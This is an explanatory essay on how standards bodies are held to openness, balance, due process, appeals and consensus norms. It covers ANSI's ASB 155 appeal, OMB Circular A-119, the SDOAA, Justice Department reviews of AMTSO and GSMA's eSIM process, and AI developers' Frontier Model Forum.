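In 2026 ANSI had to decide what its rule on dominance requires of a committee whose membership numbers appear balanced. The case concerned ASB 155, a standard on the minimum training for forensic document examiners, who study handwriting and disputed documents for use as evidence. The Academy Standards Board, part of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, had written the standard.

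An examiner named Sulner objected on behalf of himself and six others. According to ANSI (2026), he claimed that the committee had ignored a division between two competing groups and let one of them dominate. Members of the first group had trained full-time for two years, while those in the second had mostly trained part-time over four years, usually in the private sector. Sulner argued that the standard favored the first group.

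The Academy Standards Board's *ASB Response* (2026) replied that the committee had 25 voters in six interest categories, the largest of which had seven voters, or 28%. The Board had never asked applicants how they trained, so it said it couldn't have chosen them on that basis. It added that Sulner had no evidence that people with similar training voted alike, and that the standard set no maximum length for a training program.

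It also argued that compliance with ANSI's procedures is "at most one factor among many" in deciding whether someone broke antitrust law, and that ANSI's appeal panels should not decide that question. This argument agrees well with the court decisions.

The Board still lost the appeal, and ANSI reversed its approval of the standard in August 2026. According to the Academy Standards Board's *ASB – Decision of an ANSI Appeal* (2026), ANSI held that the Board had to demonstrate and document that it had prevented dominance. The Board can review its committee and submit new evidence. By this account, ANSI faulted the Board for failing to prove its compliance, which is different from finding that the full-time group had dominated the committee.

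This makes the rule on dominance stronger than its wording suggests. A body can ignore dominance until someone complains in writing, but after that, a list of categories with acceptable percentages may not be enough to answer the complaint.

Sulner's complaint also shows a weakness in the balance requirement, which is that competitors can fall into the same category. The Board separated examiners from professors, lawyers and equipment makers, but it grouped together competing examiners with different kinds of training. Similarly, the newcomer and the five established heater makers are all producers, so balance protects buyers from producers much better than it protects the newcomer from the other five. For protection from those five, the newcomer has to rely on the rule against dominance, the written answers and the appeals.

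Recognizing every disagreement as a new interest category would also cause problems, because objectors could call themselves a separate interest whenever they were losing and demand more seats. The Board had a reasonable point when it resisted classifying voters by their backgrounds.

ANSI requires accredited bodies to handle appeals promptly. *Sulner Appeal Letter* (Sulner, 2026) gives January 27, 2024 as the date of Sulner's first appeal to the Board, whose panel ruled on March 17, 2026. A wait of almost 26 months is hard to reconcile with ANSI's requirement, and a small manufacturer might not survive it.

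### Other objectors and the missing consumers

Objectors can also lose repeatedly. A coalition of construction employers fought A10.40, a standard on preventing muscle and joint injuries. An ANSI appeals panel unanimously rejected their complaints after a hearing in May 2007, and the Board of Standards Review approved the standard that July. EHS Today's *ANSI Dismisses Latest Appeal to Withdraw Construction Musculoskeletal Consensus Standard* reports that the coalition asked ANSI to suspend the approval, lost, appealed, lost again, and filed its final appeal in May 2008.

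After one of these defeats, a lawyer for the employers told ENR that ANSI hadn't addressed their main argument, that there was never a true consensus. He spoke for the losing side, but the complaint is natural in a system that mostly reviews whether a committee took the right steps, since people can take every step and still disagree strongly.

Two disputes are too few to show how often appeals succeed, and there is also little evidence on who holds committee seats. FTC staff, who examined the question most closely, were skeptical. In 1978 they objected that committees let engineers, academics and officials stand in for consumers. Their 1983 report, as Baron and colleagues describe it, found that standards bodies seldom applied quotas to the working groups that wrote the drafts, often put people in the wrong category, and had other ways to skew the result.

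Membership figures can also mislead. Hamilton reported in 1978 that manufacturers made up only about 6.5% of the members of the National Fire Protection Association. Two years later, the steel conduit makers packed its annual meeting and won the vote.

A formally open process doesn't guarantee applicants a vote. In 2018, 2020 and 2021, the Academy Standards Board received 54 applications for nine openings on its document examination committee. It filled eight and left the ninth empty because nobody had applied in the consumer category. The Board followed its rules by choosing people from underrepresented categories, but most applicants could only comment from outside the committee.

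Ordinary consumers are the hardest to recruit. ANSI cites records from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) showing that consumers made up less than 2% of participants in ISO technical committees in 2023. Those committees are international, so the American share could differ, and some standards for industrial parts don't need consumer participants. Since 2022, ANSI has run a fund that helps consumer representatives take part.

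ANSI has been less willing to change the rules. It declined to require separate producer, user and general-interest categories for consumer health and safety standards. When consumer advocates said the Essential Requirements had fundamental deficiencies, Caldas replied that none of them had ever used ANSI's appeals process. The criticism was fair, because the Academy Standards Board's case shows that an appeal can work. But Sulner was defending his own profession. A volunteer representing people who buy heaters has much less at stake personally, and is less likely to spend two years and pay a $1,200 filing fee to pursue a dispute over a tilt switch.

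## OMB Circular A-119 and the statute that borrowed its definition, 1980 to 2016

ANSI can give a standard a title, but federal agencies can create demand for it or make it binding by writing it into a regulation. Since 1980 OMB, part of the White House, has told agencies in Circular A-119 how to choose among standards. In 2004 Congress borrowed the Circular's definition of a standards body to decide which bodies get protection from antitrust suits, although the Circular itself isn't antitrust law.

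### Instructions to federal buyers and regulators

Suppose the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for federal offices, needs several thousand portable heaters. Under the Circular, it must use a voluntary consensus standard unless that would be illegal or impractical. "Impractical" has a broad meaning, which includes cases where the standard would fail to meet the agency's needs or be less useful than another one. If an agency instead writes its own specification, which OMB calls a "government-unique standard," and chooses it over a consensus standard, it must explain why to OMB through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the National Bureau of Standards.

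The circular is meant mostly to save money and use private expertise. Agencies keep their power to decide how much risk is acceptable. In its 1998 revision, OMB distinguished a "regulatory standard," which sets an overall goal, from a "technical standard," which a regulation may refer to. For example, an agency could decide how safe heaters must be and take the test for tip-over switches from a private committee.

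OMB also tells agencies to prefer performance standards, which state a required result, to prescriptive ones, which specify a design. A rule that a heater must shut off within one second of tipping over is a performance standard, which an electronic sensor could meet, while a rule requiring a mechanical tilt switch is prescriptive. A federal buyer would therefore have a reason to avoid the five heater makers' clause even if a balanced committee had written it.

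The newcomer couldn't sue to enforce that preference. According to OMB, the Circular creates no rights enforceable against the government and no new grounds for judicial review. It does tell agencies to consider the antitrust laws when they choose a standard, and in the 1998 version OMB warned that improperly conducted standards work "can suppress free and fair competition." These instructions are for the agencies as buyers and impose no duty on the heater makers.

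### The early versions

The first version of the Circular, in 1980, seems to have required more of private bodies. According to the notice Schroeder sent to participants, the legislators who limited the FTC's rulemaking power in May 1980 wrote that OMB had set out procedures for developing standards for products the government buys. The Circular therefore looked like a possible substitute for the FTC's proposed rule.

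In November 1979, according to Schroeder's notice, the FTC's staff were already reviewing whether other government reforms would reduce the need for FTC action.

OMB revised the Circular in 1982 and appears to have dropped its procedural demands on private bodies. After another revision in October 1993, the policy addressed only the conduct of agencies, according to OMB's later summary. Agencies should rely on voluntary standards where feasible and lawful, take part in standards bodies when that served the public interest, and coordinate the views of their representatives. If the procedural demands did disappear in 1982, the legislators' suggested substitute for an FTC rule had lost most of its force before the FTC's staff report came out in 1983.

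### The 1995 Act and the 1998 revision

Congress turned the policy into law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which it passed in February 1996 despite the title. The Office of Management and Budget (1996), in its proposal for the next revision, quoted the Act's central requirement that agencies "shall use technical standards that are developed or adopted by voluntary consensus standards bodies." The Act has the same exception for illegal or impractical standards. It also wrote the reporting duty into law and required OMB to send Congress a yearly summary of the agencies' explanations.

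The Act made the definition of a voluntary consensus standards body more important. In 1998 OMB defined such a body by five attributes: openness, balance of interest, due process, an appeals process and consensus. It explained only consensus, which required general agreement and a process for trying to resolve objections. The body had to consider all comments fairly, tell each objector what it had done about the objection and why, and let voting members change their votes after reviewing the comments. ANSI's recirculation step works in much the same way.

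Several commenters also asked for definitions of openness, balance and due process, but OMB decided that its existing language was "sufficient at this time." It also declined to name ANSI as the means of identifying qualifying bodies. Accreditation would remain private, and each agency could determine whether a body qualified. Another commenter wanted the definition of consensus to include "the absence of sustained opposition." OMB did not adopt that, which was probably wise, since any company willing to keep objecting could have used it as a veto.

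Much of the 1998 argument about dominance concerned the government. Some commenters feared that an agency could control a committee by chairing it or paying for it, and wanted to bar federal officials from chairing or voting. OMB refused because it read the 1995 Act as calling for full and equal participation, but it told officials to avoid undue influence and the appearance of it. Officials can also help a committee that has too few customers. A federal buyer on the heater committee, for example, would be a user whose employer pays for the trip. In 2016, OMB wrote that agency participation can help a body achieve balance.

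The 1998 revision gave private groups little reason to adopt the five attributes. OMB wrote that it had never intended agencies to discriminate among private standards based on whether a consensus body, an industry group or a single company had written them. An agency that used a closed group's standard in a regulation did not have to report doing so.

### The 2016 definition

In March 2012 OMB asked the public whether it should update the Circular. One reply, Rafferty's *Enhancing the Competitiveness of the American Standards System by Renewing Circular A-119*, urged OMB to end the ambiguity about due process in standards meant for regulatory use. OMB published a draft in February 2014 and the final version in January 2016, after receiving about 150 comments in the two rounds. The Circular now described all five attributes. Weiss, who had been a senior official in the OMB office responsible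 for the Circular, writes in *New Regulatory Policy Development* that the added detail was meant to make the attributes consistent with ANSI's rules and with World Trade Organization (WTO) principles.

Openness requires that interested parties have meaningful opportunities to participate on a nondiscriminatory basis, under transparent procedures. OMB's draft had required these opportunities "at all stages." Commenters said this was a burden and that the transparency and due process requirements already covered the need, so OMB removed the phrase. The change makes it easier for the five heater makers to write a first draft among themselves and open the process afterward. The phrase still appears in the WTO principles for international standards, which OMB attached as an annex.

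*Balance.* A broad range of parties should be meaningfully involved, "with no single interest dominating the decision-making." OMB added the words about domination after commenters said that preventing it was a key objective. The draft had called this attribute "balance of representation," and commenters asked why it no longer matched the "balance of interest" in the 1998 version and in ANSI's rules. OMB chose "balance" to avoid confusion and to leave standards bodies flexibility in how they determine it. Like ANSI, OMB wrote that the process "should" be balanced, but it used "shall" for due process and appeals.

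In the main change to the due process element, OMB cut the word "full" from the draft's "full access" to other participants' views and objections. Commenters had thought full access burdensome and impractical, and OMB replied that it only wanted an adequate record for resolving objections and appeals. Under the final wording, the newcomer should be able to read the other makers' stated objections to its sensor, but it would have a weaker claim to their emails with each other about it.

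*Appeals.* A body must have an impartial process for procedural appeals. The newcomer could appeal on the ground that the committee ignored its data, but OMB doesn't require the body to hear an appeal about whether the sensor works.

Under the 2016 revision, consensus still requires only general agreement, and the body must consider comments and objections through fair, impartial, open and transparent processes. But OMB dropped the 1998 requirements to give each objector reasons and to let members reconsider their votes. This made the definition of consensus less demanding, while the other four definitions became more specific.

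| Norm | Circular A-119 (2016) | ANSI Essential Requirements (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Meaningful, nondiscriminatory opportunities for interested parties | Participation by anyone directly and materially affected, without undue financial barriers |
| Balance | A broad range of parties; no single interest dominates | Numerical criteria that trigger outreach, plus a separate ban on dominance |
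| Due process | Notice, time to review drafts, access to objections, impartial resolution | Set comment periods and written answers to objections |
| Appeals | Impartial handling of procedural appeals | Procedural appeal to the standards body, then to ANSI |
| Consensus | General agreement after fair consideration of objections; no voting threshold | More than a simple majority; voters see unresolved objections and may change their votes |

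ANSI's rules are stricter than OMB's on nearly every point. Essential Patent Blog (2014) reported ANSI's view that a body complying with its Essential Requirements would also satisfy OMB's draft, but that a body satisfying the draft would not necessarily comply with the Essential Requirements. This is probably still true, because OMB later loosened parts of the draft.

For a standard that includes patented technology to qualify as a voluntary consensus standard, OMB requires the body to have a clear and accessible patent policy as well as the five attributes. The policy must require patent owners to license the technology to anyone implementing the standard, without discrimination and either free or for a reasonable royalty. It must also bind anyone who later buys the patent.

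### The objection from consortia

The sharpest criticism of the draft came from Updegrove (2014), a lawyer who had represented more than 100 standards organizations, most of them consortia, over 25 years. The draft explicitly favored consensus standards over other private standards, and in *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments* he argued that typical consortia couldn't meet the definition without major changes.

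Openness threatened the income of consortia, which usually give their standards away and charge companies for the right to help write them. Many traditional standards bodies instead support themselves by selling copies of their standards. If a participation fee was inconsistent with openness, or had to be very low, companies would have much less reason to join a consortium. Updegrove asked how high a fee could be, but OMB never gave a figure.

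Updegrove thought balance made little sense for most technical working groups, because people without technical knowledge wouldn't come even if attendance were free. Due process and consensus seemed to require written answers to objections, while consortia usually settled disagreements in meetings, calls or email. Few consortia had a formal appeals process, and he expected one to add weeks or months of delay. He said companies had started forming consortia in the early 1980s partly to escape this kind of delay.

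An appeals process need not delay a standard much if nobody appeals, and a consortium could keep its fees but waive them for consumer groups and small companies. Balance is a harder problem, but Updegrove conceded that ANSI's criteria "may make good sense" for health and safety standards. His case was strongest for standards that let computers and phones exchange data, where a consortium's members may include both the makers and the main users of the technology.

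Updegrove also expected overworked agency staff to ignore most of the many factors the draft listed and pick whichever standard carried the consensus label. That could mean choosing an obscure standard over one the market had already adopted. International consortia were unlikely to rewrite their rules to please one country's agencies. The preference for consensus standards also undercut American trade negotiators, who were then arguing against a European preference for traditional standards bodies. Updegrove pointed out that even ANSI had told OMB that the market should decide among standards, including non-consensus standards from consortia.

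In response, OMB kept the definition but allowed agencies to use other standards in some cases. When no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use a suitable standard from another kind of body. When a consensus standard exists but would be impractical, the agency should consider other standards widely used in the market before writing its own. An agency may also let companies choose between a consensus standard and another suitable one. Weiss linked this flexibility to emerging technologies, where products may change too quickly for the traditional process.

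In the final version, OMB no longer says flatly, as it did in 1998, that it has no preference among private standards. Its list of factors includes how closely a body followed the five attributes and whether fees or other barriers kept out small companies, public interest groups or the general public. If the five heater makers wrote their standard in closed meetings, the General Services Administration could count that against the standard but still buy heaters under it if nothing better was available. That flexibility answers most of Updegrove's objection, but it also removes much of the pressure on closed groups to open up.

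### How the definition entered antitrust law

When Congress passed the SDOAA in 2004, it took most of its definition of the organizations eligible for antitrust protection from the 1998 Circular. A qualifying body is a domestic or international organization that plans, develops, establishes or coordinates voluntary consensus standards, which is almost exactly OMB's description. Its procedures must incorporate the Circular's five attributes in a manner consistent with the Circular as revised on February 10, 1998.

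Courts judge a qualifying standards body under the rule of reason. Once the body has notified the antitrust agencies, it is liable for actual instead of triple damages on covered claims.

A federal agency can therefore use a body's standard under the Circular even if the SDOAA gives that body no protection. The heater makers' closed association might persuade an agency to adopt its standard, because the Circular lets agencies use standards from bodies that lack the five attributes. The SDOAA has no similar exception for useful standards from closed groups, so if the newcomer sued, the agency's decision wouldn't make the association a qualifying body.

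Because the statute's definition includes a date, a body claiming protection has to satisfy the 1998 text, in which OMB defined only consensus, and defined it more strictly than it does now. If the association considers the newcomer's sensor data fairly, rejects it and never writes back, it might still have reached consensus as OMB described it in 2016, but it would have trouble meeting the 1998 definition because it never told the objector what it had decided or why.

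For the other attributes, a court must interpret terms that OMB deliberately left undefined. Congress partly explained balance in its findings for the 2004 Act, where it described the aim as keeping any single group of interested persons from dominating the work. A lawyer could also cite the 2016 Circular, since OMB said it intended its description of balance to be consistent with the earlier version. That argument would be reasonable, but a judge interpreting a 2004 statute wouldn't have to accept what an executive office wrote 12 years later. Neither the findings nor the Circular sets a limit on how many seats one group may hold.

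OMB said it would review the Circular within five years of the 2016 revision, which appears to be the latest. A new version could change which standards federal agencies use, but Congress would have to amend the SDOAA to change which bodies the Act protects.

Congress also didn't set up an office to certify qualifying bodies in advance. ANSI accreditation should be good evidence that a body following ANSI's procedures qualifies, but neither OMB nor Congress made it conclusive. A consortium with its own rules has less evidence to rely on and may not find out whether it qualifies until someone has sued it, as happened in a dispute that came to involve the Justice Department in 2019.

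## Closed industry groups before the Justice Department, 2015 to 2025

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) writes a standard for testing antivirus software, and most of its members sell that software. When a testing company sued it in 2018, AMTSO claimed the protection that the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act (SDOAA) gives to bodies with balanced procedures. The Justice Department questioned whether AMTSO qualified. The department was also investigating how mobile phone operators had written the standard for electronic SIM cards. In both cases, one side of a market had most of the votes on a standard that affected the other side's business.

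### Antivirus companies and their testers

NSS Labs tested security software and sold reports comparing the products. It also tested products privately for the vendors that made them. SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again* put AMTSO's membership in 2018 at 51, including NSS Labs and most or all of the major vendors. Testers, academics, reviewers and publications could join too, so AMTSO was fairly open. NSS Labs complained that the vendors could easily outvote everyone else.

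According to NSS Labs, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer organized a meeting of vendors in San Francisco in February 2017. The vendors allegedly agreed that AMTSO would adopt a testing standard and that they would refuse to deal with any tester who didn't follow it. A working group of 20 vendors and testers wrote the standard, and AMTSO's members and board adopted it on May 22, 2018, as AMTSO (2018) announced.

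AMTSO's standard requires testers to give vendors the test plan in advance, but doesn't tell them how to test. NSS Labs said this let vendors cheat by preparing their products for the particular threats in the test. AMTSO justified the requirement in the standard's foreword, saying that secretive or unfair tests cost vendors money and make them work on passing tests instead of stopping attacks.

Both arguments have some merit. A test is less useful if vendors know what is in it, but testers also make mistakes that vendors could have caught. In 2017, NSS Labs published poor results for CrowdStrike's product. TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that when the two companies settled their lawsuits in May 2019, NSS Labs retracted those results, admitted they were incomplete and apologized.

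Three days before AMTSO adopted the standard, a Symantec employee emailed the other members. He wrote that Symantec would use the standard for all the tests it commissioned privately and wouldn't deal with a testing company that didn't follow it. NSS Labs alleged that other vendors announced the same policy at an AMTSO meeting two days later. It also alleged that vendors had agreed on license terms that barred customers from letting anyone use their copies for comparative tests.

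AMTSO says that its standard is voluntary. That doesn't rule out the alleged boycott, since the vendors could have agreed among themselves to insist on the standard. A vendor can generally choose which laboratory to hire, but an antitrust problem arises if competing vendors make that choice together.

### Balance as a question of fact

NSS Labs sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in September 2018. AMTSO asked the court to dismiss the per se claims against it, arguing that it was a standards body under the SDOAA. In April 2019, MLex's *Cybersecurity testing standards under antitrust scrutiny at Justice Department* reported that the department had opened its own civil investigation.

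That June the Department of Justice filed a statement urging the judge not to accept yet AMTSO's claim that it met every requirement of the Act. AMTSO had conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. The department argued that this made AMTSO's balance of interests a question of fact, which the court couldn't answer before seeing evidence, but it didn't say that AMTSO lacked that balance.

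The department also wanted AMTSO to bear the burden of proving that it qualified, because AMTSO knew its own procedures best and courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. The department knew of no earlier decision on who bears this burden. Placing it on the standards body would make the SDOAA much less useful for ending a lawsuit early, because the body would normally have to go through discovery before it could rely on the Act. In *Antitrust and Balance of Interests in Standards Development*, Baron and Larouche (2019) see good reasons for instead requiring the plaintiff to show that the body didn't comply.

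According to the National Law Review, Symantec replied that the department might be right about the factual question but that this made no difference. In Symantec's view, the SDOAA only means that a plaintiff has to prove actual harm to competition.

### Why NSS Labs lost

Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all the claims in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint. Her *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* left the SDOAA question undecided. She agreed that there might be factual issues, but the only one she mentioned was that AMTSO's standard covered what information testers and vendors had to exchange, not how to carry out a test. She did not mention balance as a factual issue.

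The per se claims still failed because the standard was voluntary, the members had passed it in what looked like a legitimate vote, and it offered a plausible benefit. NSS Labs also didn't compete with the vendors, whereas the classic boycott cases involve companies trying to shut out a competitor.

Under the rule of reason, NSS Labs hadn't adequately defined the markets or shown that the defendants had power in them. Freeman wrote that she couldn't tell whether Symantec and ESET made up 1% or 100% of the vendors that might become NSS Labs customers. NSS Labs also admitted that it was still testing without advance notice, which made it hard to blame its losses on AMTSO's standard rather than on the alleged boycott.

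ESET had voted against the standard, which further weakened the claims against it. NSS Labs' lawyer said at the hearing that ESET had wanted a stricter standard, but the complaint didn't allege that. Freeman also found no facts suggesting that AMTSO itself had joined a boycott. Symantec, whose employee had sent the email, chose not to contest the conspiracy allegations at this stage.

WSGR, the law firm that represented Symantec, says NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October and the defendants again moved to dismiss. On December 3, the day before its response was due, NSS Labs dropped the case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had made progress toward being "more fair and balanced in its structure." An AMTSO board member called the lawsuit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit." TechTarget reported that AMTSO wouldn't say whether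 it had changed anything because of the lawsuit.

So no court ever decided whether AMTSO was balanced. In *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, Contreras (2019) explains that a body dominated by one group can lose the SDOAA's protection, although the domination is not illegal in itself. Baron and Larouche agree, but they think Freeman may have relied too heavily on the standard being voluntary, since companies can make a voluntary standard binding in practice. If the large vendors had refused to hire testers who didn't follow the standard, testers would have had little choice but to follow it.

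### Counting the two sides separately

Baron and Larouche think the department was right to insist on balance but wrong to look only at the membership list. AMTSO said the industry had more vendors than testers. If so, it could have balanced its membership only by turning vendors away, which would have made it less open.

A standards body can count the votes of each group of members separately. AMTSO's bylaws required a majority of the testers and a majority of the vendors to approve any standard on testing, with a quorum of each group voting. Baron and Larouche consider this adequate in principle. But the version of the bylaws they cite dates from May 22, 2019, exactly a year after the members adopted the standard, so it doesn't show how AMTSO counted that vote.

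Baron and Larouche distinguish balance, which protects groups that do business with each other, from the rule against dominance, which protects competitors with rival technologies. NSS Labs described its case as vendors imposing terms on testers, which is a problem of balance. AMTSO described it as a technical dispute that had divided vendors and testers alike, and that NSS Labs had lost. In Baron and Larouche's reading, Freeman seemed to side with AMTSO.

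Requiring a separate majority from each group lets a small group block a standard that nearly everyone else wants. Contreras warns that fixed voting rules can distort decisions when a very small group gets the same voting power as a much larger one. In a body like AMTSO, a handful of testers could block a standard that dozens of vendors support. That seems acceptable when the standard governs how the testers do business, but it would be harder to justify for a standard that hardly affected them.

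### How mobile operators controlled the eSIM standard

GSMA is a London trade association with more than 750 mobile operators and over 350 other companies as members. Only the operators can be full members and serve on its board.

An eSIM is built into a phone and lets the user download a connection to an operator's network instead of inserting a new card. Easier switching helps customers and new operators but threatens established ones. In 2011, GSMA began working on what became the dominant eSIM standard. The Justice Department investigated GSMA and several carriers over the standard and closed the case in October 2016, according to MLex's *DOJ closes investigation of GSMA, mobile carriers over e-SIM standards* (2016). The department later investigated again and reached much harsher conclusions.

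The US Department of Justice's *GSMA Business Review Letter Request* (2019) describes how the process worked. A committee of operators first decided what the standard had to achieve. A second committee, made up of phone manufacturers and other companies, then designed the technology to meet those requirements. All the participants voted on the result, which needed a simple majority and then the approval of another committee of operators.

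The manufacturers could therefore attend, argue and vote, but they couldn't get anything adopted without the operators' consent. GSMA had told its operators this in a presentation explaining why it let nonmembers vote. A senior GSMA executive wrote to an American operator that "we are merely the vehicle for you, our members to use." Another executive listed restrictions that the manufacturers had accepted and wrote that few of them would have passed in any other forum.

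The department was concerned about three parts of the standard. The most serious was a requirement that every compliant phone let an operator lock the phone to its network. The standard also prohibited phones from switching networks automatically, for example to get a stronger signal or a lower price. And it allowed only one active connection at a time, so a user couldn't take work calls through one operator and personal calls through another on the same eSIM. The department acknowledged that simultaneous connections still faced technical problems, but it thought the rule would discourage anyone from solving them.

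The North American operators wanted an even stronger lock. They lost a vote on it in GSMA's regular process, which included companies from all regions. They then used GSMA's regional group, which had no other members, to start a separate process for making the lock mandatory in North America.

A manufacturer couldn't easily ignore the standard. Operators sold the great majority of smartphones in the United States, and they controlled PTCRB, a certification organization that tested phones against the standard. Until recently, PTCRB's members also had to agree not to distribute uncertified phones, a requirement PTCRB dropped after the department objected. The requirement resembled the alleged refusal to supply gas in *Radiant Burners*, since in both cases the companies that customers depended on had agreed to reject products without a certificate.

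### What the new procedure changed

GSMA proposed a new procedure, AA.35, and asked the department for a business review letter. The procedure mainly changed who wrote a standard and how the votes counted.

| Step | Earlier process | AA.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Operators set the requirements; manufacturers and others designed the technology | One group, open to all members, does both |
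| First vote | Simple majority of all participants | Consensus if possible, otherwise 71% |
| Final approval | Simple majority of a committee of operators | A majority of operators and a majority of the other members |

Operators can also hold either the chair or the deputy chair position in each group, but not both. Anyone who votes no has to explain why, and an independent panel hears appeals about any part of the process, not just the final standard. GSMA can't change the procedure without approval from both operators and non-operators.

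The 71% threshold alone would provide little protection. Operators make up roughly 68% of GSMA's members, so voting as a bloc they would fall just short if every member voted, but they would reach the threshold if a fair number of the other companies didn't vote. Requiring separate majorities in the final vote is a much stronger protection, because operators can't outvote the manufacturers there, however many operators there are. However, the department's list of improvements doesn't include opening GSMA's board to other companies.

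In its reply of November 27, 2019, the US Department of Justice said it had no present intention of challenging AA.35, GSMA's procedure for adopting standards, or of challenging a standard solely because of the process GSMA had used to adopt it. The department could still object to a standard's content. It didn't endorse AA.35 as the right model for other bodies, and it reserved the right to sue if the procedure harmed competition in practice. It also warned that AA.35 wouldn't protect any agreements members made outside the process.

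The existing standard was still in use, and the department expected GSMA to replace it with a version written under the new procedure. Although its letter was favorable, the department said it would check whether the locking feature and the limits on switching were still mandatory, and so whether fairer voting led to a different standard.

### IEEE and the committee that writes the draft

Four years earlier, the department had considered a complaint about imbalance at the drafting stage. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose standards include Wi-Fi, changed its patent policy in 2015. Companies that earned much of their revenue from licensing patents said the changes were biased against them. They also complained the temporary committee that wrote the first draft didn't adequately represent them, according to Contreras.

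Three higher IEEE bodies then approved the draft. In a business review letter that February, the department looked favorably on the process. According to Baron and Larouche, the department also warned that a process without an adequate balance of interests would raise antitrust concerns. The department sent IEEE a second letter in September 2020, which dealt mainly with the policy's effects on patent licensing.

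The complaint concerned a gap that ANSI also leaves, since it does not apply its balance criteria to working groups. In the GSMA letter, the department treated the operators' control of the initial requirements as part of the problem, even though other companies voted later. A company with a complaint like that of IEEE's critics could cite the letter, though GSMA's operators also controlled the final vote.

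The usual interest categories also didn't fit the critics. Contreras points out that ANSI's 2019 list of sample categories had no separate category for companies that depend on patent licensing. A committee could have had equal numbers of producers and users and still left these companies out.

### The warning about product fixing

In June 2025, Dina Kallay, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, said at the University of Southern California's law school that the department was looking for cases of "product-fixing." She meant competitors agreeing on which features they will or won't offer, according to Vasant (2025), *US DOJ on lookout for cases of 'product-fixing,' non-price restraints, Kallay says*. The five heater makers' ban on phone-controlled heaters would be an example. Kallay said this could happen in any group from an informal industry group to a formal standards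 body, and that companies might try to pass it off as standard setting.

She listed three features of proper standard setting, which Calsyn, Culley and colleagues (2025) quote in *DOJ Antitrust Division Warns About "Product-Fixing" Risk*. Companies must be "free to produce products consistent with the standard or not," the work must be balanced among groups with different interests, and it must follow "well-established and publicized procedures."

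This list includes balance but not appeals or consensus, unless they are part of the procedures. Voluntariness, the first mark, isn't one of the SDOAA's five attributes, though the Act does require the standards to be "voluntary." That is a demanding condition for a safety standard, because a standard that companies are free to ignore may not make anyone safer.

Calsyn and colleagues, who advise companies on antitrust law, point out that courts don't treat these marks as legal requirements. In 1986 the Supreme Court considered a dental association's ban on submitting X-rays with insurance claims. The ban probably failed all three of Kallay's tests, yet the Court applied the rule of reason and still had little difficulty condemning it.

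The per se rule applies to some agreements about products. In 1965 a federal appeals court applied it to pasta makers who had agreed to use an inferior blend of wheat to avoid competing for the better wheat, which was scarce. But in 2019 a California court declined to apply it to German car makers accused of agreeing to use only certain technical solutions. The pasta makers' agreement was obviously meant to hold down the price of an ingredient, while an agreement on technology can have legitimate reasons.

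Kallay returned to closed groups that September in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Dina Kallay Delivers Keynote at Concurrences Dinner*, saying there is "cause for antitrust concern" when a consortium favors one set of interests instead of fairly reflecting all of them. She was speaking mainly about patents. Her example was Radian Memory Systems, which had refused to join a data storage consortium because members had to license their patents to each other for free. Radian alleged that the consortium, which included its competitors and customers, put Radian's technology into the standard anyway and kept Radian out of the meetings. The department and the patent office had filed a statement in Radian's lawsuit against Samsung, warning of the potential for harm when large companies that use a technology dominate standard setting.

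Companies have little guidance beyond the department's speeches and business review letters. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines that the GSMA letter cited and had not issued a replacement by July 2026. Speeches and letters show the department's concerns at the time, but a later administration may have different ones.

### Who speaks for the people who rely on a test

Companies have a legitimate reason to help write the tests for their own products, because they know how the products work and can tell when a tester has set one up wrongly. But they also all benefit from an easy test, so competition among the vendors offered little protection in AMTSO's case. Vendors could compete over whose product was best and still agree in wanting to see the test plan first.

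Testers are the natural group to resist this, and separate majorities would give them the power to do so. But testers may also want to please vendors, who are often their customers. In 2019 NSS Labs stopped naming the vendors with low scores in one of its main tests, though buyers could still learn which products did well. Its chief executive described the new approach as "promote, not demote," TechTarget reported.

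AMTSO's bylaws divided members into testers and non-testers, so buyers of antivirus software had no separate vote. The board elected in 2025 included people from two testing companies and two vendors (AMTSO, 2025). This balanced the two industries better, but they could still agree on a standard that suited both and made test results less useful to buyers.

Giving buyers a third vote would help, though buyers with the time and expertise might be hard to find. They might well accept a compromise on advance notice. Vendors could check that the tester had installed their software correctly and dispute the results before publication, but they wouldn't learn beforehand which attacks the tester would use. Vendors would be on safer legal ground if each decided separately whether to hire testers who didn't follow the standard.

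## AI developers' safety bodies measured against the norms, 2023 to 2026

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are in much the same position as the antivirus vendors in AMTSO. They understand their products better than outsiders do, and a demanding test could delay a release or drive customers away. Some have worked together since 2023 through an association called the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

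The Forum has published its membership criteria and the make-up of its board, so anyone can compare them with the norms. SAFA is harder to judge because in late September 2026 it was still a plan that journalists had heard about from unnamed sources, and its founders hadn't decided who could join.

### An association for companies with frontier models

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, according to 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers trade associations. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole.

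The Forum identifies best practices for AI safety and security, supports the development of standards, promotes research, and helps companies share information with governments, academics and civil society. It says it doesn't lobby. It concentrates on severe risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon or plan a cyberattack.

The Forum publishes guidance and does not claim to be a consensus standards body, so it breaks no promise if it fails to meet the norms. The comparison is still useful because guidance from the leading companies can gain force later, for example if an insurer requires its customers to buy only from developers that follow it.

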